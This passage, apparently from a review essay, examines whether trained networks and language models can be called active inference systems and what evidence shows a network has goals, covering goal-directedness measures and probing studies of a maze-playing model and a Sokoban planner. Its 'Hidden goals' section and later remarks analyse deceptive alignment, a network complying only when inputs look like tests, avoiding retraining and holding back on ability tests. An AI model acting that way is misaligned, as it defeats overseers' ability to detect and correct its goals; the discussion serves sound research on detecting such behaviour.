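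The 4 per cent figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because it compares two outputs of one model. Isomura and colleagues estimated the strengths of the synapses by fitting the same model network to the recorded responses, rather than measuring them directly. The result for the responses is better evidence because electrodes recorded them, although it concerns the average of each group of neurons and not individual cells.

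The experiment tested a fitted model, which could have failed in two ways. The connections could have changed in a direction that raised free energy, as calculated from the first 10 sessions, or the predictions could have been no better than assuming that the cultures stopped changing after session 10. Either result would have counted against the model, but a defender of the principle could have responded by proposing another model.

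The rival explanation is that the network follows a familiar learning rule, in which connections strengthen between cells that are active together and a second process keeps overall activity within bounds. Earlier work by Isomura, Friston and others showed that the equations of this kind of network are the same as those for minimising free energy under a certain generative model. A neuroscientist who accepted the rule and had never heard of free energy would therefore have predicted the same responses in session 100. The data support the rule but give no reason to prefer one description of it over the other.

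Isomura and colleagues cite a theorem by which any system that minimises a cost under uncertainty can count as performing Bayesian inference. In their view, this lets them infer a generative model from a living network. It also means that any such network could have been described as Bayesian before the experiment began. A review, *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction*, calls the study the most direct evidence yet that cultured networks perform variational Bayesian inference. That seems too strong if "perform" means more than following the learning rule.

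The task is also limited as a test of purpose. The neurons could not change the stimulation they received, and the prior in the model represents how often a source is on, not how often the culture prefers it to be on. Even a perfect fit would therefore not show whether a culture prefers anything. The Pong cultures could affect their stimulation, but to attribute a preference to them, an experimenter would need to estimate it from some of their play and then use that estimate to predict what they do when the game changes.

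## Redescribing a trained network as active inference

An artificial neural network should be easier to study than neurons in a dish, because researchers can read every connection strength, or weight, and know the procedure that set it. But they can't look up the network's preferences, since the weights are unlabelled numbers. Calling such a network an active inference system may be a claim about its behaviour, about how its developers trained it, or about what it computes. It is easy to mistake support for one of these claims for support for another.

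### What training leaves behind

A policy is a mapping from observations to actions. To train one by reinforcement learning, developers let a network act, score the results with a number called the reward, and adjust the weights to make well-rewarded actions more likely. Suppose a network has a single weight, w, which starts at 0, and turns right with probability 1/(1 + exp(−w)), which is initially 0.5. After each right turn, a standard rule raises w by the reward multiplied by the probability of not turning right. If the first two right turns each earn a reward of 1, w rises to 0.5 and then to 0.88, and the probability of turning right rises to 0.62 and then to 0.71.

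If the developers stop training there, the network keeps the 0.88. This number doesn't record what the reward was for, and a longer series of smaller rewards could have produced it too. The reward function was part of the training program, which is no longer running. A larger network might come to represent the reward if that helped it act well, but training does not require it to.

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) therefore examines when a trained model will itself be an optimiser, and how its objective will differ from the loss, the score that training reduces. An Alignment Forum post, *Malign generalization without internal search*, gives an imaginary example of such a difference. A simulated lunar lander earns reward for landing between two flags. The ground between the flags is always red during training, so the network learns three rules for steering towards red, with one thruster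 setting for when the red is to the left, another for when it is to the right, and a third for when it is directly below. If the real pad is later blue and a nearby crater is red, the lander will steer competently into the crater.

### Preferences read off behaviour

The easiest way to apply active inference to a trained network is to read its preferences off its behaviour. Suppose a policy moves through a small maze with three end cells, and over many runs it finishes in them with frequencies of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.90. An observer declares that these numbers are its preferred distribution. The risk, or divergence from the preferred distribution, is then

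0.05 ln(0.05/0.05) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.05) + 0.90 ln(0.90/0.90) = 0.

If the policy's input identifies the current cell, ambiguity is also zero. Its expected free energy is then zero, the minimum for any policy.

This works for any policy, because the divergence of a distribution from itself is always zero. An untrained network that ends in each cell a third of the time also has zero risk if the observer assigns it an equal preference for each cell. Suppose a fault then keeps the trained policy out of the third cell, so that it ends in each of the other two half the time. Its risk is 2.3 under the old preference, but the observer can assign a new preference that brings the risk back to zero, as with the thermostat whose relay is stuck. This procedure excludes no policy, whereas the stricter of McGregor and colleagues' tests for as-if agents excluded random behaviour.

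The redescription also adds no predictions. The record of past runs is enough to justify the observer in expecting the same frequencies tomorrow, without any mention of preferences.

Language models are especially easy to read this way because they assign a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Software then draws the next token from that distribution. A commenter on *Why simulator AIs want to be active inference AIs*, another Alignment Forum post, suggests that a model given the words "The cat sat on" wants to observe "the mat" and acts to make this happen. The same reasoning would imply that a die loaded to land on six wants to land on six. A commenter on the lunar lander post makes a similar objection, that we could describe a calculator as maximising the probability of whatever output its source code produces, but we would learn nothing beyond what is already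 in the code.

### Reward rewritten as a preference

A less arbitrary approach starts from the reward, r, that the developers used. It converts rewards into prior probabilities with the exponential rule, written here as exp(r/β), so a smaller β now means a sharper preference. With rewards of 0 and 1 and β = 1, the preferred probabilities are 0.27 and 0.73.

A policy can fail by this standard, because what counts as a reward doesn't depend on what the policy does. When β is 1, a policy that earns the reward only half the time has a risk of 0.12. But the translation changes the task slightly. A policy that always earns the reward has a risk of 0.31, while one that earns it 73 per cent of the time has a risk of zero. An agent that minimised risk alone would therefore miss the reward about one time in four even if it could always earn it, which an ordinary reward maximiser would never do. Adjusting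 β can make this discrepancy as small as anyone likes.

Machine learning researchers have a closely related method called control as inference. It adds an imaginary variable that records whether an action was optimal, then computes the probability of each action given that it was optimal. Suppose two actions are equally likely beforehand and have rewards of 0 and −1. The method sets the probability that an action is optimal to exp(r), where r is its reward, which gives 1 for the better action and 0.37 for the worse. By Bayes's theorem, the probabilities of the two actions given optimality are 0.73 and 0.27, and the agent chooses its actions with these probabilities.

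Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020), in *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference*, found that the main difference between the two approaches is how they encode the goal. Active inference biases the agent's model towards observations the agent prefers, while control as inference keeps the model accurate and adds the goal separately, much as Yon and colleagues would keep desires apart from beliefs. In his doctoral thesis, *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021), Beren Millidge describes this as encoding goals through priors in active inference and through conditioning in control as inference. The choice affects exploration, since expected free energy rewards an agent for seeking information, while control as inference only encourages it to vary its actions at random.

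Developers can use either method to find out which policy a training procedure favours. But the variable called "optimal" is part of the derivation. A trained network need not contain anything that corresponds to it, and the network with one weight of 0.88 does not.

### Fine-tuning as a Bayesian update

The same mathematics describes a common way of training language models. Developers first train a model to predict text. They then fine-tune it to earn reward from a second model, which predicts what people prefer, and subtract a penalty for moving too far from the original. If π₀ is the original model's distribution over texts and π the new one's, the quantity to maximise is

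E[r] − β D_KL[π || π₀].

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best possible π is proportional to π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β). The original model, π₀, acts as the prior, and the reward acts as evidence that updates it. Suppose the original model answers an awkward question politely 10 per cent of the time and rudely otherwise, and that polite answers earn a reward of 1 and rude ones 0. The ideal fine-tuned model is then polite 23 per cent of the time if β is 1, and 86 per cent of the time if β is 0.25.

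Without the penalty, the best policy would put all its probability on the single text with the highest reward. Korbak and colleagues report that something like this happens in practice, when models trained only for reward become repetitive and less fluent. They add that another fine-tuning method gets comparable results by reducing a divergence in a way that isn't equivalent to maximising reward. They conclude that the divergence explains the success of penalised fine-tuning, and that calling it reinforcement learning is "just a redescription".

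This is a good argument about which description of training explains more, but the formula gives the ideal result of training, which real training may not reach. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that explicit penalties often change little compared with stopping training early. Korbak and colleagues also acknowledge that their account doesn't explain why reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence from the original model, as other researchers had found.

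Even if training reached the ideal, we wouldn't know how the model produced its answers. Korbak and colleagues discuss a chatbot that must never use a curse word. Developers can fine-tune the network until cursing has a probability of zero, or they can leave the network alone and add a filter that discards any reply containing a curse and has the network generate another. In principle, both systems produce the same distribution over replies, so the Bayesian formula fits both. But the filtered system generates candidates and checks them against a standard, while the fine-tuned network may just write polite text.

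### Networks that compute beliefs and preferences

A stronger claim is that the network itself computes beliefs, preferences and errors. This would mean that some of its internal states track hidden features of the world, others specify which observations it should bring about, and the gap between them helps select its actions. Unlike the two redescriptions, this claim could be false of a network that earns the highest possible reward. The lunar lander, for example, does perfectly well in training with three rules.

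Engineers can make the claim true by building a system with those parts. *Spike-based Belief Propagation in Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes a controller that infers its next actions from a model that explicitly includes preferred future observations. Changing those preferences would change how the controller acts.

*Active Inference as Context Acquisition for AI Agents* (Dutta, Ramachandran and Sra, 2026) proposes a similar layer for AI agents that have to decide whether to ask a question before starting a task. The layer holds a probability for each thing the user might mean and predicts what each question would reveal. The agent asks a question only if the expected information outweighs the burden of asking. Suppose there are 25 equally likely possibilities. A yes-or-no question that splits them 12 to 13 yields almost one bit of information, while one that splits them 5 to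 20 yields 0.72. If the burden of asking is equivalent to 0.8 bits, only the more even question is worth asking.

In a game of this kind, Dutta and colleagues compared the questions chosen by seven language models with an optimal strategy. They can calculate the exact uncertainty at each step from the table of possible answers, whatever happens inside the model. A model that matched the optimal strategy would be good at asking questions, but its score wouldn't show that it held 25 probabilities. Dutta and colleagues present active inference as a design principle for this layer, not as a rival to reinforcement learning.

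*Distributional Active Inference* (Akgül, Baykal and colleagues, 2026) describes a more ambitious design. Many reinforcement learning methods estimate the average return of an action, meaning the total reward that follows it, with later rewards counting for less. Distributional methods estimate how probable each possible return is. Akgül and colleagues set the preferred probability of a course of events in proportion to exp(return), which applies the reward formula to whole histories. They also add an encoder that groups similar states, so the network can learn about many states at once.

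Akgül and colleagues tested the algorithm on 19 simulated control tasks, some with soft robots and some in which the network saw only images. It had the best average rank in all three groups of tasks. On final return, its average ranks were 1.6, 1.5 and 2.0, while the same algorithm without the active inference part ranked 2.0, 2.6 and 3.8. It needed about 12 per cent more computing time. Ranks don't show how large the improvements were, but the result is encouraging for engineers, especially as they write that active inference had not previously brought major practical gains to the best reinforcement learning methods.

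The experiment provides less evidence about goals. Akgül and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm has no explicit expected free energy objective and doesn't separate the value of information from the value of reward. In a grid world they designed, the algorithm beat the ordinary distributional method when the two-dimensional grid had a hidden one-dimensional structure, but only matched it otherwise. This suggests that much of the advantage comes from grouping states.

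The control tasks also used a "critic" network, which estimates returns during training, and an "actor" network, which learns to choose actions with high estimated returns. After training, an actor of this type can run without its critic. So even here, the preference distribution may have shaped the policy without being represented in it.

### Language models and the missing loop

Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023), in *Predictive Minds*, made the best-known case that language models are already close to being active inference systems. Their argument goes:

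1. Active inference systems have a generative model and adjust it to reduce prediction error. Training does the same for language models.
2. Language models also act, because their text affects the world. People publish it, carry out the plans in it, feed it into other software and learn ideas from it.
3. Some of these effects later appear in the text on which developers train new models.
4. But new training runs happened only about once a year, so this loop between action and perception was slow and mostly open.
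5. As the loop tightens, models should become more agentic and learn to change the world to match their predictions.

Kulveit and colleagues were responding to Pezzulo and colleagues, who think the difference between living things and language models is more fundamental, because living things learn their models through purposive interaction with the world, while language models learn theirs from text. Kulveit and colleagues expected this difference to mostly disappear. They foresaw three ways the loop from a model's output back to its training could close: developers train new models on published text generated by older models, they fine-tune models on conversations with users, or they update a model continuously as people use it.

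The third step is sound, and the forum post that preceded the paper gives a good example. Suppose a model finds an unusually clear way to explain a formula. Users repeat the explanation in papers and blogs, and the next model trains on that writing. The computation that produced the explanation now predicts the text better than before, so training reinforces it.

The argument from there to agency is weaker. In this example, training and the internet together change the world to fit a model's outputs, and neither model needs to represent that result or prefer it. The forum post warns that none of this means that GPT, the language model it discusses, will "want" anything. Kulveit and colleagues are less cautious and predict a drive to modify the world that comes purely from the objective of minimising prediction error. Yet they also describe the view that a trained model is distinct from its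 training process and need not share its objective. If that view is right, training that reduces prediction error doesn't by itself give the model a drive to reduce it.

A system also needs something that makes it act on an error instead of accepting it. The thermostat warms the room only because its prior at 21 degrees doesn't shift with the evidence. A language model told that a room is at 17 degrees will normally go on to write about a room at 17 degrees. A commenter on the forum post imagines a model writing a history of human tools while some outside process keeps inserting words. If the inserted words are random, the model returns to its subject, which looks like correction by feedback. If they are about bronze, it starts to describe the Bronze Age, so it follows the disturbance instead of resisting it.

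Another commenter asks where a model would get the optimistic expectations that goal-directed active inference requires. Kulveit replies that evolution probably fixed such expectations in animals through signals from inside the body, such as those for hunger and temperature. A language model has no such signals. Fine-tuning might provide a substitute, but then the goal would come from the reward developers chose, and the loop would only give the model a way to pursue it.

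On the podcast AXRP, Kulveit again asked what to expect if the loop tightens or closes (*Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (2024)). Tool-using agents have since closed one version of it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, describes tools as the main bridge between a model's internal reasoning and its actions in the world. Such an agent can operate a browser or a desktop, or it can run a program, read the error message, change a line and run the program again. Each result enters the text that the model reads before choosing its next action, so the model now perceives the effects of its actions within seconds.

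Kulveit and colleagues counted live web search as a minimal version of the loop, but they were mainly interested in what happens when a model's actions in use affect its later training. A typical tool-using agent does not quite fit that description, because its weights stay fixed during the task and only the text in front of the model changes. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) includes a closed loop of sensing and acting in its definition of a physical agent, but it also requires the system to perform inference between the two. A closed loop alone is not enough for active inference, because a robot vacuum cleaner that turns whenever it hits a wall has one too.

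Language models have become more agentic since 2023, as Kulveit and colleagues predicted. But they predicted this could happen without anyone trying to make the models more agent-like, and developers have been trying hard to do so by rewarding models for completing tasks with tools. Such rewards would make models better at pursuing tasks whether or not active inference describes them. A better test would be to tighten the feedback loop for a model trained only to predict and see whether it began to make its surroundings more predictable.

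### A lookup table and a planner

Two systems can behave identically even if only one of them plans. Imagine a robot in a maze with 20 positions and one exit. At each position, its program uses a map to work out where each possible move would lead, then chooses the move that leaves the shortest route to the exit. An engineer runs this program once from every position and lists the 20 moves it chooses. A second robot only looks up its position in the list and makes the move written there.

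The robots finish in the same places equally often, so an observer who infers preferences from behaviour will attribute the same ones to both. If the engineer gives a reward of 1 for reaching the exit, converting that reward to preferences with exp(r/β) also gives the same distribution for both. The observer can calculate the expected free energy of each robot's route, and the scores will be equal. But only the planner predicts the results of moves it doesn't make and uses those predictions to choose. The engineer did the second robot's planning in advance, so it does no internal search when it moves.

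This difference matters even if the two behave the same in tests, because nobody tests a complicated system on every possible input. If a new wall appears and the engineer adds it to the planner's map, the planner will find another route, while the table still contains the old moves. The engineer could add entries for such changes, but the table would grow very quickly. With ten doors that may each be open or shut, it would need 20,480 entries.

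This gives some reason to expect search in networks that cope with many new situations, because a compact planner can replace an enormous table. In the comments on the lunar lander post, Evan Hubinger, a co-author of *Risks from Learned Optimization*, argues that capabilities robust enough to pose a serious risk probably require optimisation, though he says he is pretty uncertain. According to the post, however, an agent could have fixed rules for choosing among many subroutines, some of which search. For example, one subroutine might calculate the fastest route to Paris, while a simple rule based on what the agent sees determines whether to go there.

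People disagree about what to call such an agent's objective. The post gives the example of someone whose instructions are to become a doctor if a coin lands heads and a lawyer if it lands tails. We could invent a single objective that this person maximises, but it seems more natural to state the rule. Hubinger thinks that an objective with separate cases is reasonable and that researchers could probably find it inside a network. He seems right when there are only a few cases, as there are here, but an "objective" with 20,480 cases would only restate the table.

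Trained networks may fall somewhere between the two robots. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* reports structured, planning-like behaviour in networks that forage in a simulated world with predators and patches of food that run out. Their designers had given them no explicit memory module or model of the world. A trained network may therefore have a planning component that its designers didn't build in, though planning-like behaviour alone doesn't show that it does.

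### Hidden goals

The difference between a description of behaviour and a claim about computation matters most for deceptive alignment. This is the worry that a model has a goal its trainers don't share, but pretends to share theirs during training so that they won't change its own. Suppose one model really has its trainers' goal and another pretends perfectly. They give the same answers and earn the same reward in training, so an observer will infer the same preferences from their behaviour. Both may also match the distribution that the Bayesian account of fine-tuning describes.

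The description is therefore no evidence for or against a hidden goal. A developer who thought there was a 5 per cent chance of one before hearing that the model minimises free energy should still think so afterwards, because the same description would have been available in either case. It would be a mistake to feel reassured because fine-tuning is "only" a Bayesian update of a text predictor, or alarmed because active inference systems change the world to fit their predictions. Both reactions treat a description of behaviour or training as a discovery about the trained network.

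If a researcher looked inside the network and found no internal search, that would be a real discovery, but it wouldn't show that the network has no goals. *Risks from Learned Optimization* counts a system as an optimiser only if it searches internally for options that score well on an explicitly represented objective. *Selection vs Control* points out that this definition leaves out control processes such as thermostats. It would also leave out the lunar lander, which pursues red ground by fixed rules. A network could learn a rule such as "comply when the input looks like a test". Whether following that rule would count as feigning is debatable, because the network need not represent what the trainers want, but it could be about as dangerous as feigning to the people using the network.

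*Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* argues that networks without search may even be more likely to have the wrong goal. Such a network can still store knowledge of its goal separately from knowledge of the world and combine the two when it acts. Training can then raise its score by improving its knowledge of the world, including how to cooperate with training, without changing the goal. The post adds that a goal helps such a network only if it makes the problem simpler. For the lander, "go to the red ground" is easier to follow than "land wherever the trainers would want". This argument is about what training might produce, and no one has shown that a particular network developed this way. It is also less persuasive where the trainers' own goal is the simplest guide to what earns reward.

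## Evidence that would show a network has goals

A developer can't use a description that fits every network to determine whether a particular one has a hidden goal. Attributing a goal to a network is more than labeling it when the attribution helps explain or predict the network's behavior.

Attributing a goal to a network could help an observer predict what it will do in situations the observer has not seen. "It is heading for the landing pad" and "it is heading for red ground" describe the lunar lander equally well in training, but only the second predicts that it will steer into a red crater. An attribution could also be shorter than a list of reactions. "It takes the shortest open route to the exit" replaces all 20,480 entries in the maze robot's table.

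The hardest task is to find an internal state that, when altered, changes the goal the network pursues. A thermostat's dial is such a state. Turning it from 21 to 25 makes the thermostat hold the room at a different temperature, and the thermostat still works as well as before. Cutting a wire would also change the room's temperature, but that shows only that the wire mattered. The equivalent evidence in a network would be a change that leaves it pursuing a different goal just as competently.

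A thermostat does well on all of these tests, so they only test for a goal in the modest sense of a stored standard. We would need separate evidence to show that a network plans.

### How well a goal predicts behaviour

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure based on Dennett's intentional stance, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It measures how much better an observer can predict a system's actions by assuming that the system pursues a given goal instead of acting at random.

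The goal takes the form of a utility function, which gives each outcome a number. A system can pursue a goal clumsily, so MacDermott and colleagues consider every level of success it might achieve, and for each level they assume the most random behaviour that achieves it. For a single decision, this gives each action a probability π_β(a) proportional to exp(βU), where U is the utility expected from the action. This is the same exponential rule that turns rewards into preferences. A β of zero means random choice, and a large β means near-perfect pursuit of the goal. With n possible actions, the score is

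MEG = max_β E[ln π_β(a) − ln(1/n)],

where E averages over what the system actually does.

Their example is a mouse that sees cheese on its left or right and moves towards it 80 per cent of the time. If reaching the cheese has a utility of 1 and missing it has a utility of −1, the best β is 0.69, which predicts a move towards the cheese with a probability of 0.8. The average log probability of the mouse's moves is then −0.50, compared with −0.69 for random guessing, and the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions, and so does one that always avoids it, because its behaviour is just as predictable. This evidence adds up over repeated trials. After 20 trials, the 80 per cent mouse has typically provided 3.9 nats, which makes its moves about 47 times as probable if it pursues cheese as if it moves at random.

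MacDermott and colleagues also scored simulated agents crossing a small, windy grid beside a cliff. The score fell as the agents made more random moves. It also fell as the goal region grew, because the agents could then succeed more easily by luck. But the score stayed high when the algorithm searched for the utility function that best predicted the behaviour. The agents always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal than the one in their reward function predicted their behaviour better.

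The score depends heavily on which outcomes the observer considers. A mouse that always turns left scores zero for obtaining cheese and 0.69 for ending up on the left. If the outcomes include the system's own actions, every deterministic policy can get the maximum score, for the same reason that the jammed governor could be assigned a goal. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by leaving the actions out, and warn that scoring a language model on its own text would reveal little.

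One of their theorems bears on hidden goals. If a system can affect a distant outcome only through an intermediate one, it scores at least as high for the intermediate outcome as for the distant one. For example, if a model completes tasks only to avoid retraining, and has no other influence over whether its developers retrain it, it will score at least as high for completing tasks as for avoiding retraining.

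MEG also covers only the situations in which someone observed the system, as MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge. The planner and the lookup table in the maze get the same score unless someone also tests them with a new wall in place.

### Effort relative to ability

A low MEG score may mean that a system doesn't have the goal, or just that it isn't good at achieving it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two by comparing a model's performance with what its own abilities allow:

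GD = (R − R₀) / (R_c − R₀).

Here R is the model's average result, R₀ is the result of acting at random, and R_c is the result the model would get if it used its relevant abilities fully.

Suppose the task is to measure four blocks with a noisy tool and stack the two tallest. Random choices give towers that average 15 centimetres. One model measures accurately when measuring is its only task, and with that accuracy its towers could average 16.8 centimetres. They actually average 16.2, so it gains 1.2 of the possible 1.8 centimetres over random choice and scores 0.67. Another model measures badly, and its accuracy would allow an average of only 15.9 centimetres. If its towers reach that average, it scores 1 despite building lower towers than the first model, because it makes full use of its measuring ability.

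Everitt and colleagues gave tasks like this to eight language models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. The tasks included measuring, dividing up to five blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, and building the towers when one action in five could fail at random. The researchers estimated R_c by testing each ability separately and simulating a model that used them all.

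Most of the models scored below 1, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements of each block when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Long conversations don't fully explain this, because the Gemini models generally did better when the experimenters led them through the same steps one at a time in a conversation at least as long. Telling one model to "really go for it" helped but did not close the gap. The models ranked in much the same order on every task, so the score may reflect a fairly stable trait.

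Developers have since trained models much more heavily on long tasks, so these scores are a poor guide to current systems. The method will remain useful after the results are out of date, but it measures only pursuit of the goal in the prompt. A model that stops measuring early may be indifferent to the tower, or fine-tuning may have given it a competing tendency to finish quickly, as Everitt and colleagues point out. A model with a hidden goal could score 1 by complying fully, or by holding back equally on the task and on the separate tests of ability, which would make R_c too low.

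### A map inside a language model

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a model's behaviour and examined its internal states. The model, OpenAI's openly available GPT-OSS-20B, received a text picture of a grid with walls and a goal square, and chose one move at a time. It chose an optimal move 97 per cent of the time on grids 7 squares wide and 79 per cent on grids 15 squares wide. Rotating a grid, reflecting it, or swapping the start and the goal made no significant difference.

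When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key. When the experimenters removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs. When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key 67 per cent of the time. The hypothesis that the model is trying to reach the goal square therefore predicts most of its behaviour, but not its tendency to pick up useless keys. Arghal and colleagues suspect this tendency comes from the association between keys and progress in games.

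Arghal and colleagues used probes, small classifiers trained to read some property off a network's activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input). Before the model reasoned, a probe could identify the contents of about 70 per cent of the grid's squares. The resulting map was imprecise about walls but placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average. The researchers then compared the model's moves with this map. On average, 82.5 per cent of the moves were optimal on the map, as were 58 per cent of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid. They conclude that many of the errors came from a faulty map and not from the lack of a goal.

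The idea is good, but the results support it only weakly. About 87 per cent of the moves were optimal on the real grid, so the real grid predicted the model's behaviour better than the model's supposed beliefs did. Arghal and colleagues think this is because they made the probe pick one location for the agent and one for the goal. Allowing several candidate locations improves the match, but it also makes more moves count as optimal. The 58 per cent figure is hard to judge for a similar reason. One or two of the four moves are usually optimal, so some mistakes would count as optimal even on a map with random errors.

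Another probe, used to look for plans, identified the model's next move correctly 66 per cent of the time after the model had reasoned and 42 per cent before, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. It got all of the first five moves correct at best 7 per cent of the time, compared with 0.1 per cent for guessing. Guessing is a low baseline, though, because a probe that had learned only that routes often continue straight would also beat it.

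Arghal and colleagues also replaced some of the model's activations with activations from a grid in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else. This changed the model's moves only when they did it in every layer at once, and only at the text describing the grid or just before the answer. Replacing activations in a single layer, at the kind of position where the probes had found the map, had no effect. So the model may not be using the map that the probes found there.

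### Plans inside a Sokoban player

The evidence is much better for a smaller network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The network repeats its computation several times before each move and carries information from one move to the next. Its developers trained it on reward alone and gave it no explicit model of the game.

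In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network playing a box-pushing game. They trained probes to read from the network, for each square, which way it would later push a box off that square and from which side the player would next enter it. When the predictions were drawn as arrows on the board, they mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes became more accurate when the experimenters made the network wait five steps before playing.

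Bush and colleagues then tested whether the network acts on these plans. They designed levels with a short route and a long one, then added patterns from the probes to the network's activations. These patterns marked the short route as unused and the start of the long route as used. When added to the last of the network's three layers, they made the player walk the long way in 98.8 per cent of cases and push a box the long way in 80.6 per cent. Random patterns of a similar size did so in 27.8 and 4.1 per cent of cases, respectively.

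*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of the mechanism in a network of the same design. The network's memory consists of 96 channels, each a grid of numbers laid over the board, and 59 of them store routes. In a channel for "right", for example, a high number on a square means a box there will go right. The weights extend each route one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Obstacles add negative numbers, which spread back along a route and erase it. When two routes compete, the stronger suppresses the weaker.

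When Taufeeque and colleagues stopped the 59 route channels from carrying information between steps, the share of levels solved dropped by 57.6 per cent. It dropped by 10.5 per cent when they did the same to the other 37 channels, and by 41.3 per cent when they did it to a random 37 of the route channels. They found the same kinds of mechanism in four more networks they trained separately.

This is internal search, because the network produces alternative routes, drops those that run into obstacles, and settles on one before it moves. Taufeeque and colleagues go further and call the network a mesa-optimiser, the term in *Risks from Learned Optimization* for a trained model that is itself an optimiser. Part of their case is that the network's learned values differ from its reward. The reward subtracts 0.1 for every step, but the numbers in the route channels don't reflect a route's length.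 The network usually takes the shorter route because the two ends of a short route meet sooner, and the researchers used this to make it take a longer one. An observer could correctly predict that the network will favour short routes but wrongly suppose that it compares their lengths.

It is less clear whether anyone has found a state that sets the network's goal. The interventions by Bush and colleagues changed the route, but the boxes still ended up on the targets. If an experimenter wrote a false target into the channels that mark targets, and the network then pushed a box onto that empty square, its belief about where a target is would have changed, but its goal would be the same. A network with a new goal might, for example, push boxes into corners with equal skill. There may be no single state that could produce this change, because the weights make the network start its planned routes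 at the targets. The network would then still have a goal, but it would be built into how the network plans instead of stored separately.

### Whether goals are in the eye of the beholder

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score describes how well a modelling framework fits a system, not a property of the system itself.

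Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's cases involve goals that behaviour can't affect. If MacDermott and colleagues' mouse is in a grid with no cheese, wandering about is as good a way of getting cheese as any other. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that the measure, MEG, is too permissive. But every mouse in that grid has a MEG of zero, as they acknowledge in a footnote, and it seems more natural to read a zero as no evidence of a goal than as a goal that everything shares. The case does expose a different weakness, because a mouse that searches every corner for the missing cheese also scores zero. The 1943 definition similarly could not count a cat at an empty mouse-hole as purposeful. The remedy is to put cheese in the grid on some trials.

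They also ask how finely to describe a goal. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger. An experimenter can distinguish these possibilities by swapping the cheese or feeding the mouse beforehand, just as a towed noise-maker would distinguish a torpedo's possible targets. Finer distinctions will always remain, but that doesn't make the goal a matter of opinion, any more than a thermometer that reads to a tenth of a degree makes temperature one. The mouse may also have no internal state that distinguishes cheddar from brie, in which case its goal is no more specific than "cheese".

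If two mice race for the same cheese, each has to allow for what the other will do, and the calculations grow exponentially with the number of decisions. Goals therefore take a lot of computation to measure with these methods, but that doesn't make them subjective. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves say that failing to measure something isn't evidence that it is absent.

Rajcic and Søgaard argue against probes on the grounds that very different internal arrangements can produce the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to predict from the raw weights which task each network had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance, and Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks don't encode goals directly. But running each network on examples of both tasks would presumably show which one it had learned, so the weights do contain the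 answer, in a form the classifiers couldn't decode. The Sokoban researchers avoided this problem by studying the activations of one network at a time.

Their point about the outside world is harder to answer. A mouse may find cheese by looking for something yellow, and there may be nothing inside it that settles whether its goal is cheese or yellow things. The same is true of the lander and its red ground. An internal state can show what a system responds to, but the right description of its goal may also depend on the system's surroundings and history.

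Rajcic and Søgaard are right about MEG, because its value depends on outcomes and utility functions that the observer chooses. They accept that such measures can be useful if researchers are open about their assumptions. Their conclusion fits the Sokoban results less well. Calling the 59 channels a plan is an interpretation, but the network solves far fewer levels without the channels' memory, and that result doesn't depend on the interpretation.

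### What active inference could add

None of these measures or experiments needed expected free energy. To add something, active inference has to make predictions that an ordinary account of reward-seeking does not. Suppose we turn a network's reward into preferred observations with the exponential rule. The expected free energy of a plan is then

G = −βE[r] − information gain + a constant,

where r is the reward. A reward-seeker with the same β differs only in leaving out the information gain. If the whole world is visible and every action has a certain result, there is nothing to learn, so the two accounts predict exactly the same behaviour. Sokoban is such a world, and so are the grids that Arghal and colleagues used. Any test has to hide something.

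One test offers information that pays nothing. A button shows what is in a sealed box, and the contents never affect the reward. Pressing it wastes a little time, so a somewhat random reward-seeker presses it on 20 per cent of its opportunities. If an active inference agent chooses plans in proportion to exp(−G), each nat of information multiplies the odds of pressing by e:

| What the button shows | Information gain | Reward-seeker presses | Active inference agent presses |
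|---|---|---|---|
| A random pattern | 0 | 20% | 20% |
| Which of two objects is in the box | 0.69 | 20% | 33% |
| Which of eight objects is in the box | 2.08 | 20% | 67% |
| Which of eight, when the agent already knows | 0 | 20% | 20% |

Like the scrambled signal in the rat's maze, the random pattern would reveal a system that looks regardless of what it can learn. The button that shows a known answer would reveal a habit of pressing buttons, which is a real risk given GPT-OSS-20B's trouble with keys. A network might also look in the box because looking usually helped in training, but a habit of always looking would not follow the steps in the table. The block-measuring experiment gives a small reason to doubt that language models would show a positive result. The models measured too little even when the information was useful, and a preference for information should have made them measure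 more. An experimenter would still need to check that a model can use hidden information when it is useful, because Arghal and colleagues found that language model agents, including leading ones, did badly in partly hidden grids.

Varying a sensor's precision could separate a network's beliefs from its preferences. Suppose a network controls a heater and gets a reward for keeping a room at 21 degrees. It has learned that the room is usually at 15, and its sensor now reads 19. The experimenter varies the sensor's precision, tells the network the precision each time, and records how high it turns the heater. The network must have been trained with sensors of varying precision, or it would not have learned to respond to the changes.

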